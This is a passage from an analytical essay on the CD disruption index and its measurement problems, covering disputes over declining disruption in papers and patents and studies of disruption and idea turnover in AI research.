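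The critics have a stronger case on the size of the decline. A fall of 0.082 is about a sixth of the original fall in the social sciences and less than a quarter of that in the physical sciences. The comparison is rough, because the model controls for other citation habits as well as missing references, but it suggests that most of the headline decline did not come from comparable papers becoming less disruptive. For patents, roughly half of the original decline remains.

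Park and colleagues equate the remaining decline for papers with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). The size of this gap is hard to interpret because Gebhart and Funk found that Nobel-winning papers rank only slightly above the median paper on the index.

The original team also defends including papers that really have no references. Some founding works cited nothing, such as Gabor's paper introducing holography and Kanner's clinical definition of autism. These examples are a good reason not to treat every such paper as an error, but they don't justify giving it a score of 1. The index is supposed to measure whether later researchers stopped citing a paper's predecessors, which is impossible when the paper cites none. Kanner's paper would score 1 whether it had transformed psychiatry or been cited only once.

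The argument has continued since August. Holst and colleagues posted a further reply on GitHub, and according to The Economist, Holst answers that his team has reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds there too. Funk told the magazine that Holst's team had done the reconstruction improperly. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, do not take sides, but they blame closed data for much of the dispute. The original team's licence did not allow it to share the Web of Science records, so the critics used a different database. The two sides now accuse each other over the differences, and outsiders could have checked both analyses if the data had been open.

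In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that there were signs of a compromise. It would help a great deal if someone with access to Web of Science opened a few hundred of the papers that scored 1 and counted the references in each.

### Longer reference lists

The CD index can drift downwards even if every record is complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, attribute this drift to growth in the number of papers and the length of their reference lists. They extended the argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), using the example of *Nature*, where the average article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. The number of new citations each year across the whole literature doubles about every 14 years.

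Longer reference lists tend to shift later papers from nI to nJ, because a paper that cites the focal paper counts towards nJ if it also cites even one of the focal paper's references. If a later paper has an independent 2 per cent chance of citing each of the focal paper's n references, the probability that it cites at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| References in the focal paper | Chance that a later paper cites at least one | nI | nJ | (nI − nJ) / (nI + nJ) |
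|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 82 | 18 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 33% | 67 | 33 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 55% | 45 | 55 | −0.10 |

The balance turns negative at about 35 references. The paper then looks consolidating rather than disruptive, even though later researchers are no more attached to any given earlier work. In practice, people who cite one paper on a topic tend to cite related papers too, so the actual effect is probably weaker. But later papers' reference lists have also been growing, which would raise the 2 per cent.

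Longer reference lists also increase nK, the number of papers that cite the focal paper's references but not the focal paper. Petersen and colleagues show that the ratio of nK to the number of citations the focal paper receives should grow in proportion to the average length of a reference list. A paper with a balance of 0.5 and a ratio of 9 scores 0.5 / (1 + 9), or 0.05. If reference lists triple in length, the ratio rises to 27 and the score falls to about 0.02.

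One version of the 2023 study's correction for growing reference lists subtracts the number of a paper's references from nK. But nK is usually so large that this changes the score very little. If nI is 10, nJ is 5, nK is 500 and the paper has 30 references, the correction raises the score only from 0.0097 to 0.0103.

Petersen and colleagues tested their argument with simulated citation networks and by comparing two article formats in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Between 2011 and 2015, the journal published both standard articles and longer online ones, which had longer reference lists but were otherwise very similar. They take the difference in scores between the two formats as evidence that longer lists lower the scores. Researchers may choose the longer format for a different kind of project, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. Petersen and colleagues also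 analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and, after controlling for reference lists and missing data, found a negligible trend over time, with scores rising slightly from 2005.

Park, Leahey and Funk respond to this analysis in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of the literature that they co-wrote. They object that the analysis begins after the steepest part of the decline, and that it leaves out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may remove disruptive work. Both objections limit what the analysis can show about the decades after 1945. They do not rebut the mechanism, though, and the later period is more relevant to modern AI.

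In their reply to Holst, Park and colleagues also defend the decline by dropping nK from the formula and excluding zero-reference records. The average paper still falls by 16 percentile points in Web of Science and by almost 10 in SciSciNet between 1945 and 2010. These changes remove one effect of longer reference lists but leave the one in the table, which does not involve nK.

Percentiles may also make the decline look bigger than it is. Petersen and colleagues point out that CD scores are packed so tightly around zero that a tiny change in score can move a paper past a large share of the others. Their point was about earlier work on team size, but it applies to any analysis that converts the ordinary CD index to percentiles. That includes another analysis in the same reply, in which the average paper fell by 15.5 points.

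Both sides also compare the real citation network with networks in which a program has shuffled the citations at random, while keeping the number that each paper makes and receives. Holst and colleagues found that the average CD score declines almost exactly as much in the shuffled networks as in the real one, and concluded that the decline could not come from researchers' choices about what to cite. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling preserves nK, so both kinds of network should show a similar decline. When they left nK out, the score fell in the real network and stayed flat in the shuffled ones. But they also explained that shuffling leaves almost no later papers that cite both a focal paper and its references, which puts the shuffled score at about 1 in every year. Because 1 is the maximum, the shuffled score would stay flat whatever happened to reference lists, which makes it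 a poor baseline.

In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), Fang and Evans use 23 million papers to separate the two parts of the formula. They find that the trend looks different without nK, and that the growth of nK should be treated separately from changes in how later papers cite the focal paper. They do not think this necessarily contradicts the 2023 study, but it means that a falling CD score can reflect a growing literature around a paper rather than a change in how later papers cite it.

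Whether to correct for longer reference lists depends on why they grew. If they grew because online journals lifted page limits and search engines made it easy to find things to cite, the extra references are mostly noise. But if researchers now depend on more earlier work than they used to, longer lists are part of the consolidation that the index is supposed to detect, and correcting for them would remove some of the real trend. Both explanations are probably true, but we can't separate them using citation counts, because a reference that shaped a paper looks the same in a database as one added at the last minute.

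### Missing citations to early patents

The measured decline in patent disruption has a more specific problem, because the database behind the 2023 study begins in 1976 and the analysis had no record of citations to earlier patents. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) gives two examples. A patent from 1980 cites 13 others, all from between 1958 and 1974, so it appears in the data with no references. A patent from 2003 cites 11, all from 1987 or later, and all of them appear in the data.

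In the data that omit older citations, 38 per cent of patents from 1980 have no references. When Macher and colleagues restore those citations, the share falls to less than 2 per cent. The average disruption score for 1980 also falls, from 0.39 to 0.09, while the scores for recent years barely change. They calculate that the missing citations account for 88 per cent of the measured decline between 1980 and 2010.

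They then moved the cut-off to show that it caused the apparent decline. When they discarded citations to patents from before 1986, a steep decline appeared in the years after 1986, and a 1996 cut-off likewise produced one after 1996. This is the clearest demonstration in the debate, because it shows that the choice of cut-off determines when the decline appears.

Macher and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction. After a change in US law, patents increasingly cited published applications as well as granted patents. The 2023 study did not count those citations, which inflated recent scores. With both corrections, the average score falls slightly between 1980 and 2016 and is fairly stable from 2005. The number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubles after 1980, and in information technology it rises almost twentyfold. Because the total number of patents also grew, these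 counts do not show that the typical patent became more disruptive.

The original team's inventory lists this work as an exception to the general decline because it found that highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008. That does not address the missing citations. Neither does the fall of 0.155 that Park and colleagues found with the critics' regression, because they ran it on the original patent data. The regression adjusts for patents that lost all their references but not for those that lost some. Suppose an early patent had ten references and the database kept only two. If a later patent had a 2 per cent chance of citing each one, it would share at least one recorded reference with the early patent 4 per cent of the time instead of 18, so the early patent would still look too disruptive. The evidence for a decline is therefore weaker for patents than for papers, although more of the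 patent decline remained after the regression.

### The inventory of 105 studies

Defenders of the decline also argue that many other researchers have found it. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, refers to "more than 100 independent studies". The inventory by Wu and colleagues lists 105, most of which report a decline. Its five authors include all three who wrote the disputed study. They decided which studies to include and how to summarise them, and they added comments defending their own position, though this is no reason to dismiss the inventory.

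Wu and colleagues began with 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known papers on disruption, two of which Funk co-wrote. They kept empirical studies that reported a trend over time, whatever its direction. They included studies in which the trend was a side result, which should reduce the effect of the bias towards publishing striking findings. Some entries are weak evidence, however. One on pharmacy counts as evidence of decline because its list of disruptive papers contained few recent ones, but this could be because recent papers have had less time to attract citations.

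Calling the studies independent is also an overstatement. The inventory lists 20 that used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large open database, and seven that used SciSciNet, which derives from it. Two others appear to analyse the same 41 million papers from OpenAlex. The reply to Holst is one of the 105. The original team also counts studies based on SciSciNet as support, which is awkward because it criticises that database for "severe quality issues". If the CD index falls because reference lists get longer, a hundred studies that use it on growing collections of papers will find a decline, and their agreement will be weak evidence about its cause.

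Studies that don't use citations are more valuable because missing references and longer reference lists can't affect them. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies measured how often new firms displace established ones, or how much new cars and mobile phones differ from earlier models. Researchers have also studied Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints.

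This evidence makes it harder to dismiss the decline as a quirk of reference lists, but most of it is not about scientific papers. Some of it may also have a version of the problem with early patents. The earliest items in any collection have few predecessors to resemble, so they tend to look original. In the study of mobile phones, all four companies' most disruptive products came from their first product lines. Among the woodblock prints, disruptiveness fell overall but remained stable within individual schools, which suggests that at least part of the decline came from a change in the mix of schools.

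The text analysis in the 2023 study needs similar caution. It found that the ratio of distinct words to total words in paper titles had fallen by 76.5 to 88 per cent since 1945. But this ratio tends to fall as a collection of text grows, because common words recur, even if researchers have as many new things to write about as before.

Wu and colleagues make a better argument from the exceptions. Some studies found rising scores in fetal surgery, and others found them in AI research after 2014. Wu and colleagues doubt that a mechanical fault would produce this pattern. The exceptions count against a fault that affects every field equally, but reference lists and databases change at different rates in different fields. Macher and colleagues found that missing patent citations distorted mechanical engineering the most and information technology the least, probably because newer technologies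 cite fewer old patents. A fault that distorts newer fields less would make them look like exceptions.

### Comparisons over time and between fields

The average CD score of papers probably fell after 1945, though by much less than 90 per cent. A decline remains in the critics' own model. Park and colleagues also cite Yu, Rahwan and Jia, who analysed 114 million papers and still found a decline after addressing both zero-reference records and citation inflation. It is unknown how much of the decline reflects a change in research rather than in referencing. The trend since the mid-1990s is weaker still, and its direction seems to depend on the method. Petersen and colleagues report that Bentley and others found the index rising from the early 1990s to 2013 when they weighted it to allow for the growth of the literature.

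The number of highly disruptive works may be less stable than it appears, because records with no references get the highest disruption scores. A fall in these false positives could hide a rise in works that are actually disruptive, as seems to have happened with patents. For papers, one study in the inventory found that the number of highly disruptive works in OpenAlex was stable between 1965 and 2020, even as the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly half to under a fifth. This gives some support to the original finding, but the support depends on how the study treated records without references.

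Differences between fields are harder to interpret than trends. The social sciences had the highest average CD index throughout the 2023 study, and a blog post, *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), relays a partial explanation. Social scientists cite many books, which Web of Science does not index, so the CD index misses many of their references. The post also says that a systematic review can score as disruptive when later authors cite it instead of the studies it summarises, which would raise the average in fields that publish many reviews. By 2010 the social sciences averaged 0.04 and the physical sciences zero. A share of zero-reference records just 4 percentage points higher in the social sciences would be enough to explain that gap.

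The index is more reliable for comparing papers from the same field, year and database that have recorded references and reference lists of similar length. If one group of such papers scores higher than another, missing data and citation inflation are unlikely to fully explain the difference. A comparison over a few years within one field can also be informative if a check shows that the field's referencing habits changed little. Comparing AI's average score in the 1980s with its average today would fail most of these conditions, as would comparing AI with physics.

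## Disruption scores for machine learning papers and patents

Researchers who have scored AI papers and patents disagree about whether the field is becoming more or less disruptive. The inventory by Wu and colleagues lists three studies that found a decline: Cao and Cai (2026) on AI patents, Kun Tang and colleagues (2024) on the text of AI papers, and van Zutphen's master's thesis, *Disruption in Marketing academia* (2023), which used AI journals as a benchmark for marketing journals. According to the inventory, *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024) found a long decline and then a rise from 2014.

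Four other studies add to the disagreement. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that scores rose sharply after 2010. *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research* (Lau and Lau) found a dip and a recovery in the early 2020s. Huang found little change among submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) found scores close to zero throughout the years when transformers took over language processing.

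| Study | Data | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Li and Yi | 646,100 AI papers, 1950–2019, Microsoft Academic Graph | Disruptiveness percentile | Down until 2014, then reportedly up |
| Liang and colleagues | AI conference papers, 1995–2020, Microsoft Academic Graph | CD index | Up sharply after 2010 |
| van Zutphen | Four AI journals, 1980–2020, Web of Science | Variant of the CD index | Down in the most recent years |
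| Kun Tang and colleagues | 665,000 papers by AI researchers, 1961–2023, Scopus | Text-based score | Down |
| Cao and Cai | US AI patents, 1976–2020 | Disruption score | Down over the last two decades |
| Lau and Lau | 16,202 conference papers, 2020–2024, OpenAlex | DI5nok | Down in 2021, up in 2023 and 2024 |
| Huang | 36,113 ICLR submissions, 2017–2025 | Embedding measure | Roughly flat |
| Ustyuzhanin and colleagues | Language-processing papers, 2013–2022 | CD5 and two other scores | Near zero throughout |

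### Evidence for a rise

The inventory's evidence for a rise may come from a misreading. Wu and colleagues quote Tang, Li and Yi as finding "startling upward trends" in the average disruptiveness percentile after 2014, but in the study's abstract those words describe affiliation diversity, or how varied authors' institutions are. The rise could still be real, because the inventory points to a specific chart and Tang, Li and Yi may have used the phrase for both trends. Their main result is that papers with diverse affiliations were 1.75 per cent less disruptive than papers from similar institutions.

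A rise in the average percentile would be ambiguous anyway. If Tang, Li and Yi had ranked AI papers only against other AI papers from the same year, the average would be about 50 every year, so they must have used a wider comparison, such as all papers from the same year or AI papers from every year. If they used all papers from the same year, the average for AI papers could rise just because scores fell faster in the rest of science.

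Liang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used raw scores and covered the conferences where AI researchers publish most of their work. The rise appeared among university, company and mixed teams. Short citation windows probably don't explain it. Liang and colleagues copied the database in late 2021, so their newest papers had little time to attract citations. But Zhou and colleagues found that CD scores tend to go up as citations accumulate, so short windows should have lowered the newest papers' scores and hidden a rise.

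Liang and colleagues do not explain how they treated records with no references, and even a small increase in the share of these records could raise the average disruption score noticeably. Their study also uses the same database as Tang, Li and Yi's, so errors in the database may affect both. The inventory omits Liang and colleagues' study, although the study reports a trend over time and cites one of the four papers that Wu and colleagues used to find studies.

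The Hong Kong result is much weaker. Lau and Lau were undergraduates and describe the work in a short blog post. They collected papers from four leading conferences, which by their own figures published about 5,150 papers in 2020 and 11,150 in 2024. Those two years alone total more than the 16,202 papers in their five-year sample, so the sample must be missing a large share of the papers. Nearly 60 per cent of the sample came from a single computer vision conference.

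The choice of index adds another problem. If OpenAlex has recorded fewer than five references for a paper, no later paper can reach DI5nok's threshold of five shared references, so the paper will score 1 as soon as a later paper cites it without citing any of those references. Records for new papers are often incomplete, so this could produce a rise in scores in the last two years of the sample. Papers from 2024 also had at most about two years to attract citations.

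Huang describes the trend at ICLR as essentially flat, but the yearly average on the embedding measure ranged from a high of 0.82 in 2017 to a low of 0.75 in 2024. That gap is not trivial, at about two thirds of the typical spread between papers in a single year. But the conference received only 489 submissions in 2017, compared with 11,663 in 2025, so the first year may be unrepresentative. The averages are more trustworthy than the scores of individual papers. When Huang generated the random walks differently, the new ranking of papers had a slight negative correlation with the old one.

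### Evidence for a decline

Van Zutphen found that AI journals were still becoming less disruptive while marketing journals had begun to recover. The AI sample consisted of four long-established journals, including *Artificial Intelligence* and the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, and no conference papers, so it missed AlexNet, the transformer paper and GPT-3. Disruption could have risen at conferences while it fell in these journals. Researchers with a new approach may have taken it to conferences, where publication is faster, while the journals received more extensions of older work.

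Kun Tang and colleagues' result is the hardest to dismiss, because their score compares the content of papers rather than their citations. They also found that researchers who had started their careers earlier tended to be more disruptive. But text-based scores can also overstate how disruptive the earliest papers in a collection were, and this collection begins in 1961, when AI was only a few years old. A downward trend over six decades could also include a brief reversal near the end.

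For patents, Cao and Cai report that disruption scores declined in nearly every branch of AI, and write that the technology has "entered the track of consolidation". The gap in records of citations to patents from before 1976 matters less here than for patents in general, because it mostly distorts scores from the 1980s and this decline came later. Their result is compatible with the surge in highly disruptive information technology patents that Macher and colleagues found, because the number of such patents can rise while the average score falls, and because information technology is a much wider category than AI.

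Disruption scores for patents and papers could move in opposite directions for a simpler reason. A company that uses a neural network to sort parcels or read X-rays may patent the application, and later patents on similar applications will cite it along with its predecessors. Many such patents would lower the average score even if they followed a revolution in research. Falling patent scores may therefore be a sign that companies are exploiting a new paradigm, and they provide little evidence about how it arose.

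### How the index treats landmark papers

Disruption measures can be tested on a known case, the replacement of recurrent networks by transformers. Recurrent networks process a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of what came before. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues used a language model to classify the methods described in the abstracts of language-processing papers. The share of papers using recurrent networks fell from 43 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent in 2022, while the share using transformers rose from zero to 47 per cent. A good measure of disruption at the level of architectures should have detected such a clear replacement.

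None of the three citation scores detected the change. CD5 stayed near zero, as did SciSciNet's ready-made disruption score and a variant that leaves out nK (the papers that cite only a focal paper's references). The variant's result is the most informative. Its near-zero score means that about as many later papers cited a work with its references as without them, so the fame of the references can't fully explain the near-zero scores. The embedding measure and a program trained to predict CD scores from text didn't detect the change either.

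Ustyuzhanin and colleagues propose an alternative based on what authors assume in their abstracts. They report that it gave a signal in early 2016, about six years before CD5 could have been calculated for the transformer paper, but most of that lead comes from the five-year wait that CD5 requires. The signal also appeared when an unusually large share of papers relied on recurrent networks, more than a year before the transformer paper was published, so the method seems to have detected the peak of the old architecture rather than the arrival of its successor.

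An example in Fang and Evans's *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* helps explain why the citation scores missed the change. The transformer's attention mechanism came from a 2014 paper on machine translation, which cited the paper that introduced LSTM, a popular kind of recurrent network. The transformer paper cites both, so the disruption index counts its citation of the translation paper as consolidating. This slightly lowers the translation paper's score, even though that paper is the transformer's closest ancestor. The citation of the LSTM paper counts as disruptive, because the transformer paper cites none of the LSTM paper's own references, and this raises the score of a paper whose kind of network the transformer replaced.

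Published scores for landmark papers are similarly hard to interpret. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues give 0.10 for the translation paper and −0.06 for the paper introducing BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released in 2018. They could not score the transformer paper because OpenAlex splits it across several records. Liang and colleagues' supplement ranks the transformer paper among the ten most disruptive in their sample. That ranking is surprising for a paper with such famous references and could be the result of an incomplete record in their database, though it may be right.

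The transformer paper cites Adam, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training, and ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network whose shortcuts between layers made much deeper networks practical. Both are among the most cited works in science. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60,000 later papers cite the transformer paper but none of its references, 40,000 cite it and at least one of them, and 300,000 cite only the references. The transformer paper then scores (60,000 − 40,000) / 400,000, or 0.05. If it had not cited Adam and ResNet, perhaps half of the 40,000 would move into the first group and the 300,000 would shrink to 50,000. The score would then be (80,000 − 20,000) / 150,000, or 0.4. A score can therefore depend heavily on whether a paper cites its tools, even though those tools have nothing to do with the methods the paper replaced.

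AlexNet's references include Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, a statistical method that biologists, economists and many others use. A paper that cites Breiman without citing AlexNet adds to AlexNet's nK, even if it has nothing to do with images. AlexNet also cites the paper introducing ImageNet, the collection of photographs it was trained on, and vision researchers often cite the two together. These joint citations make AlexNet look consolidating, although it displaced the hand-designed features that earlier systems relied on.

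ResNet probably looks consolidating too, and with more justification. It cites AlexNet and several other deep networks, and researchers who compare image-recognition systems tend to cite those papers alongside it. GPT-3's reference list has more than a hundred entries, which must lower its score. If a later paper had an independent 2 per cent chance of citing each reference, it would cite at least one of 100 references 87 per cent of the time. GPT-3 would then look strongly consolidating whether or not anyone thought it had started a new paradigm.

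AI researchers usually post a preprint before a conference accepts their paper, so a rival team can read and cite it within weeks. Huang looked for simultaneous discoveries at ICLR and found only four candidate pairs on the same topic. Huang suggests that fast circulation turns parallel discoveries into chains of citations. If so, AI papers may often get the lower disruption scores that result when two teams cite each other.

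Despite these problems, disruption scores seem to carry some information about practical influence. In *科学论文的颠覆性与其技术影响的关系研究*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 680,000 AI papers and found that patents were more likely to cite the more disruptive ones, and did so sooner and for longer. They acknowledge that they did not account for why patents cite papers, and a link with influence is not evidence that the papers replaced anything.

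### Companies, universities and borrowed methods

Liang and colleagues found that papers written entirely by company researchers averaged 42 per cent higher on the CD index than papers written entirely by academics. The scores are so close to zero that a large percentage can be a small absolute difference. If academic papers averaged 0.010, for example, company papers would average only about 0.014. The evidence for a difference is also weaker than reported, because they give the probability of seeing such a gap by chance as less than 0.001, but their test statistic of 2.75 implies about 0.006.

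They suggest that companies more often publish new network architectures, which make earlier ones obsolete. Academic papers scored higher on novelty, which measures how unusual a paper's combination of cited journals and conferences is. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. If both results are right, companies produced more of the papers that later researchers cited without also citing the work those papers built on, while universities explored more unusual combinations of ideas.

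Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite of Liang and colleagues. They followed 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, and Wu and colleagues report that researchers became less disruptive after moving from universities to companies. Liang and colleagues compared different papers, whereas Jurowetzki and colleagues followed the same people over time, so both could be right if companies hire unusually disruptive researchers who did their most disruptive work before joining. Neither result shows whether the field as a whole is changing paradigms, though a growing flow of researchers into companies could affect the average disruption score.

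Machine learning can be disruptive outside its own field. Wu and colleagues (2023, a different Wu) studied economics papers from 2001 to 2020 and found that those related to machine learning were more disruptive than the others, with the gap widening after 2010. The methods may well have been a new paradigm for economists, although machine learning researchers would have seen the papers as applications of methods they already had. The gap may also come partly from citation habits, because many later papers will cite an economics paper that draws on neural network research without citing the research itself.

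### Young fields and a single takeover

We need to know how disruption scores usually change as a field ages before treating a decline as bad news about AI. Singh and colleagues (2022) followed 175 fields using 1.5 million articles from the preprint site arXiv, and Wu and colleagues report that disruption was highest when a field was being created and fell as it matured. Huang and Li (2024) found a similar decline on a smaller scale, in work between 2009 and 2022 on MOEA/D, an algorithm for problems with several competing goals. Some decline is therefore normal, and the fall in AI scores before 2014 needs no special explanation.

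This life cycle may partly be an artifact of how the scores are calculated. Later papers cite the field's famous founders, which pushes their own scores towards zero even if their ideas are just as original. But a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues found that scientists who explored new topics were more disruptive than those who exploited familiar ones, so the scores may partly reflect exploration.

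A rise after 2010 or 2014 is unusual against this baseline. It looks as if AI became a young field again, which is roughly what happened when deep learning displaced older methods. A single paradigm could produce this rise. As it spreads through a field, researchers stop citing the methods it replaced. Papers published during the change then score as more disruptive, because later researchers cite them without their references and less often cite those references alone.

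Suppose that a typical paper attracts 20 citations, whether it appears before, during or after a takeover.

| When the paper appears | nI | nJ | nK | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 8 | 12 | 200 | −0.02 |
| During the takeover | 14 | 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| After the takeover | 8 | 12 | 2,000 | −0.002 |

A paper published while a new paradigm is taking over mostly cites older work that its readers are abandoning, so it looks disruptive even if it is ordinary. A paper published afterwards cites the new paradigm's founding works, which everyone else cites too, so it looks less disruptive. The average score therefore rises and then falls, even though the paradigm has changed only once.

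The timing of the rise that Liang and colleagues found fits this account. It began after 2010, whereas AlexNet appeared at the end of 2012. A paper from 2011 could not have built on AlexNet, but many of its citations would have come from researchers who had since switched to deep learning and stopped citing older work. Its score could therefore go up because of that switch, even if the paper contributed nothing to it. This counts against reading the rise as a growing supply of disruptive ideas, though a change in database coverage could also explain it.

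The exploitation and succession hypotheses both allow for a rise in disruption scores around the time that deep learning took over. Under the exploitation hypothesis, scores should then have fallen back and stayed low as researchers worked on improving deep learning, whereas under the succession hypothesis there should have been further rises as new paradigms at the same level kept replacing it. Most of the data end too soon to tell which happened, since a five-year score for a paper published in 2021 became available only this year. The later rise in Lau and Lau's sample is too doubtful to count as a second rise.

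A lack of further rises would be weak evidence for exploitation, because the scores did not detect the change from recurrent networks to transformers. They may detect a new method's takeover only when researchers start citing different literature. Deep learning displaced methods that had their own founding papers, whereas researchers who adopted transformers still cited much of the same work on training and network design. Computer vision would be a good test, since convolutional networks such as AlexNet took over after 2012 and many researchers began using transformers for images after 2020. If complete records showed a rise around the first change but not the second, the index would be tracking changes in the literature researchers cite and missing changes of architecture within deep learning.

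## Concentration of attention and turnover of ideas in AI research

Disruption scores depend on how later papers cite a single work, and they did not detect the replacement of recurrent networks by transformers. Measuring what a whole field is working on may be more useful. Under the exploitation hypothesis, researchers should gather around one approach and stay there, whereas under the succession hypothesis they should eventually regroup around another. Most measures of a whole field use the words in papers or the movements of authors, so missing references can't distort them, though measures based on words have other problems.

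The most ambitious attempt is by Lu and colleagues, who analysed 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each AI breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one needs.

### How far attention has narrowed

Lu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has nearly everything. For each year, they took the ten keywords that best distinguished each abstract from the others, counted how many papers shared each keyword, and sorted the counts from the smallest (x₁) to the largest (xₙ). If T is the total of all the counts, the coefficient is

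G = 2(1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ) / (nT) − (n + 1) / n

Suppose four keywords appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers. G is then 600 / 400 − 1.25, or 0.25. If the counts change to 10, 15, 25 and 50, G rises to about 0.33.

The real coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades and then rose to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. In the example, a rise of roughly that size takes the most popular keyword from 40 to 50 per cent of the total. Attention has narrowed but is still spread across more than one topic. Citations also became more unequal. Their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

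Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent. To see whether researchers were switching fields, Lu and colleagues labelled each author's output in each year as mainly AI, systems or theory, and counted a move whenever the label changed. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81 per cent were into AI.

The 53.81 per cent share of moves that went into AI is less dramatic than it sounds, because there were only three labels and the count covers every year since 1990. Moves out of AI can make up at most the remaining 46.19 per cent, so AI's net gain was at least 7.6 per cent of all moves, or about 70,000. Someone who alternates between computer vision papers and database papers would count as moving each time. The AI category also includes fuzzy logic and QR codes, so its growth is not the same as the growth of deep learning.

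Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar narrowing by a different method. They used the full text of about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025 and treated each paper as a probability distribution over its terms. They calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If each paper uses only two terms, equally often, and they have one term in common, the distance is 0.71.

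Topic diversity is the average distance between pairs of papers. Measured on scientific terms, it fell in computer science by 0.0019 a year until 2022 and by 0.0011 a year afterwards, and barely changed in mathematics and physics. The declines are small because two random papers share hardly any terms, which keeps the average close to 1.

The decline was under way by 2015, two years before the transformer, and it slowed slightly after language models came into general use. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) had already reported that the thematic diversity of AI preprints was stagnating, and that work involving companies was narrower than academic work. The transformer therefore seems unlikely to have started the trend, although it may have strengthened it.

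Some of the decline may also come from formatting. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical papers to standard passages on licensing and authors' roles, which they then removed. They did not correct for this in computer science, where the share of papers with a section called "Related Work" or similar rose from 32 to 66 per cent.

A more important limitation here is that both studies measure computer science as a whole, so they will record narrowing if AI grows relative to the rest of the field, even if AI research stays as varied as it was. If AI's share of papers rises from 40 to 55 per cent, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 16 to 30 per cent, which alone would bring the average pair closer together.

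### Births and deaths of ideas

To follow the turnover of ideas, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea with a life cycle:

- A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next.
- It is born in the first year in which it is stable.
- It dies once it has gone three years in a row without being stable.
- It revives if it becomes stable again.
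- The active population is every noun that has ever been stable, minus those currently dead.

Suppose at least ten papers use a noun each year from 2008 to 2014, and then it becomes rare. The noun is born in 2008, is last stable in 2013 and dies in 2016. If ten papers use it in each of 2021 and 2022, it revives in 2021.

The share of nouns that were new rose sharply around AlexNet in 2012 and again around the transformer in 2017, and declined after each. AI gained more new nouns and lost fewer than the rest of computer science, where the share of new nouns fell below its pre-2012 level. This fits poorly with the claim that AI is running out of new ideas, since new nouns are scarcer in the rest of the field.

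The evidence for exhaustion comes from the active population. Ecologists call the largest population that an environment can support its carrying capacity, and Lu and colleagues fitted a curve with such a ceiling to three periods: before 2012, 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The curve is

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The population starts near n₀ and levels off at n₀ + K. Its speed of growth is set by r, and growth begins to slow in year t₀. After a later year, t_d, the curve is multiplied by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), which makes the population shrink at the rate r_d. A program fits these six values to the data in each period. The population fell a little below its ceiling after AlexNet and much further below it after the transformer. Since 2022, the curve has begun to bend downwards again before reaching a new ceiling.

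These curves are weak evidence. The years from 2012 to 2017 supply only six points, and a formula with six adjustable values can fit almost any six points. Deaths are also recorded late. A noun that died in 2017 was last stable in 2014, so the drop at the end of the AlexNet period consists of words that researchers had abandoned within about two years of AlexNet. Those words look more like terms from the methods that deep learning replaced than like ideas it had exhausted.

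The results for the most recent years are the least reliable. No noun can qualify as stable in 2025, because that would take data from 2026. Lu and colleagues copied the database in December 2025, and if any of that year's papers were missing, some nouns would also lose their stable status in 2024. Both problems reduce births and add deaths in the same years as the latest downturn. Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim.

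A noun is also a poor stand-in for an idea. "Attention" was an ordinary word long before 2017, so the central idea of the transformer may not have been counted as a birth. The threshold of ten papers also makes the number of births depend on the size of the literature. A term that appears in one paper in 30,000 will miss the threshold in a year with 200,000 papers and pass it in a year with 400,000, even without a new idea. Writing habits change as well. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 common words that surged after 2022, which they link to the use of language models.

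Lu and colleagues answer that the pattern is the same when they use a second program to extract nouns, and when they use phrases instead of single words. The result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the software, and phrases can capture terms such as "language model". Neither check addresses the size of the literature or old terms that acquire new meanings. A shortage of new terms also doesn't imply slower progress in what AI can do. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress sped up greatly in the year after these data end.

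### Whether a breakthrough uses up the ideas for the next

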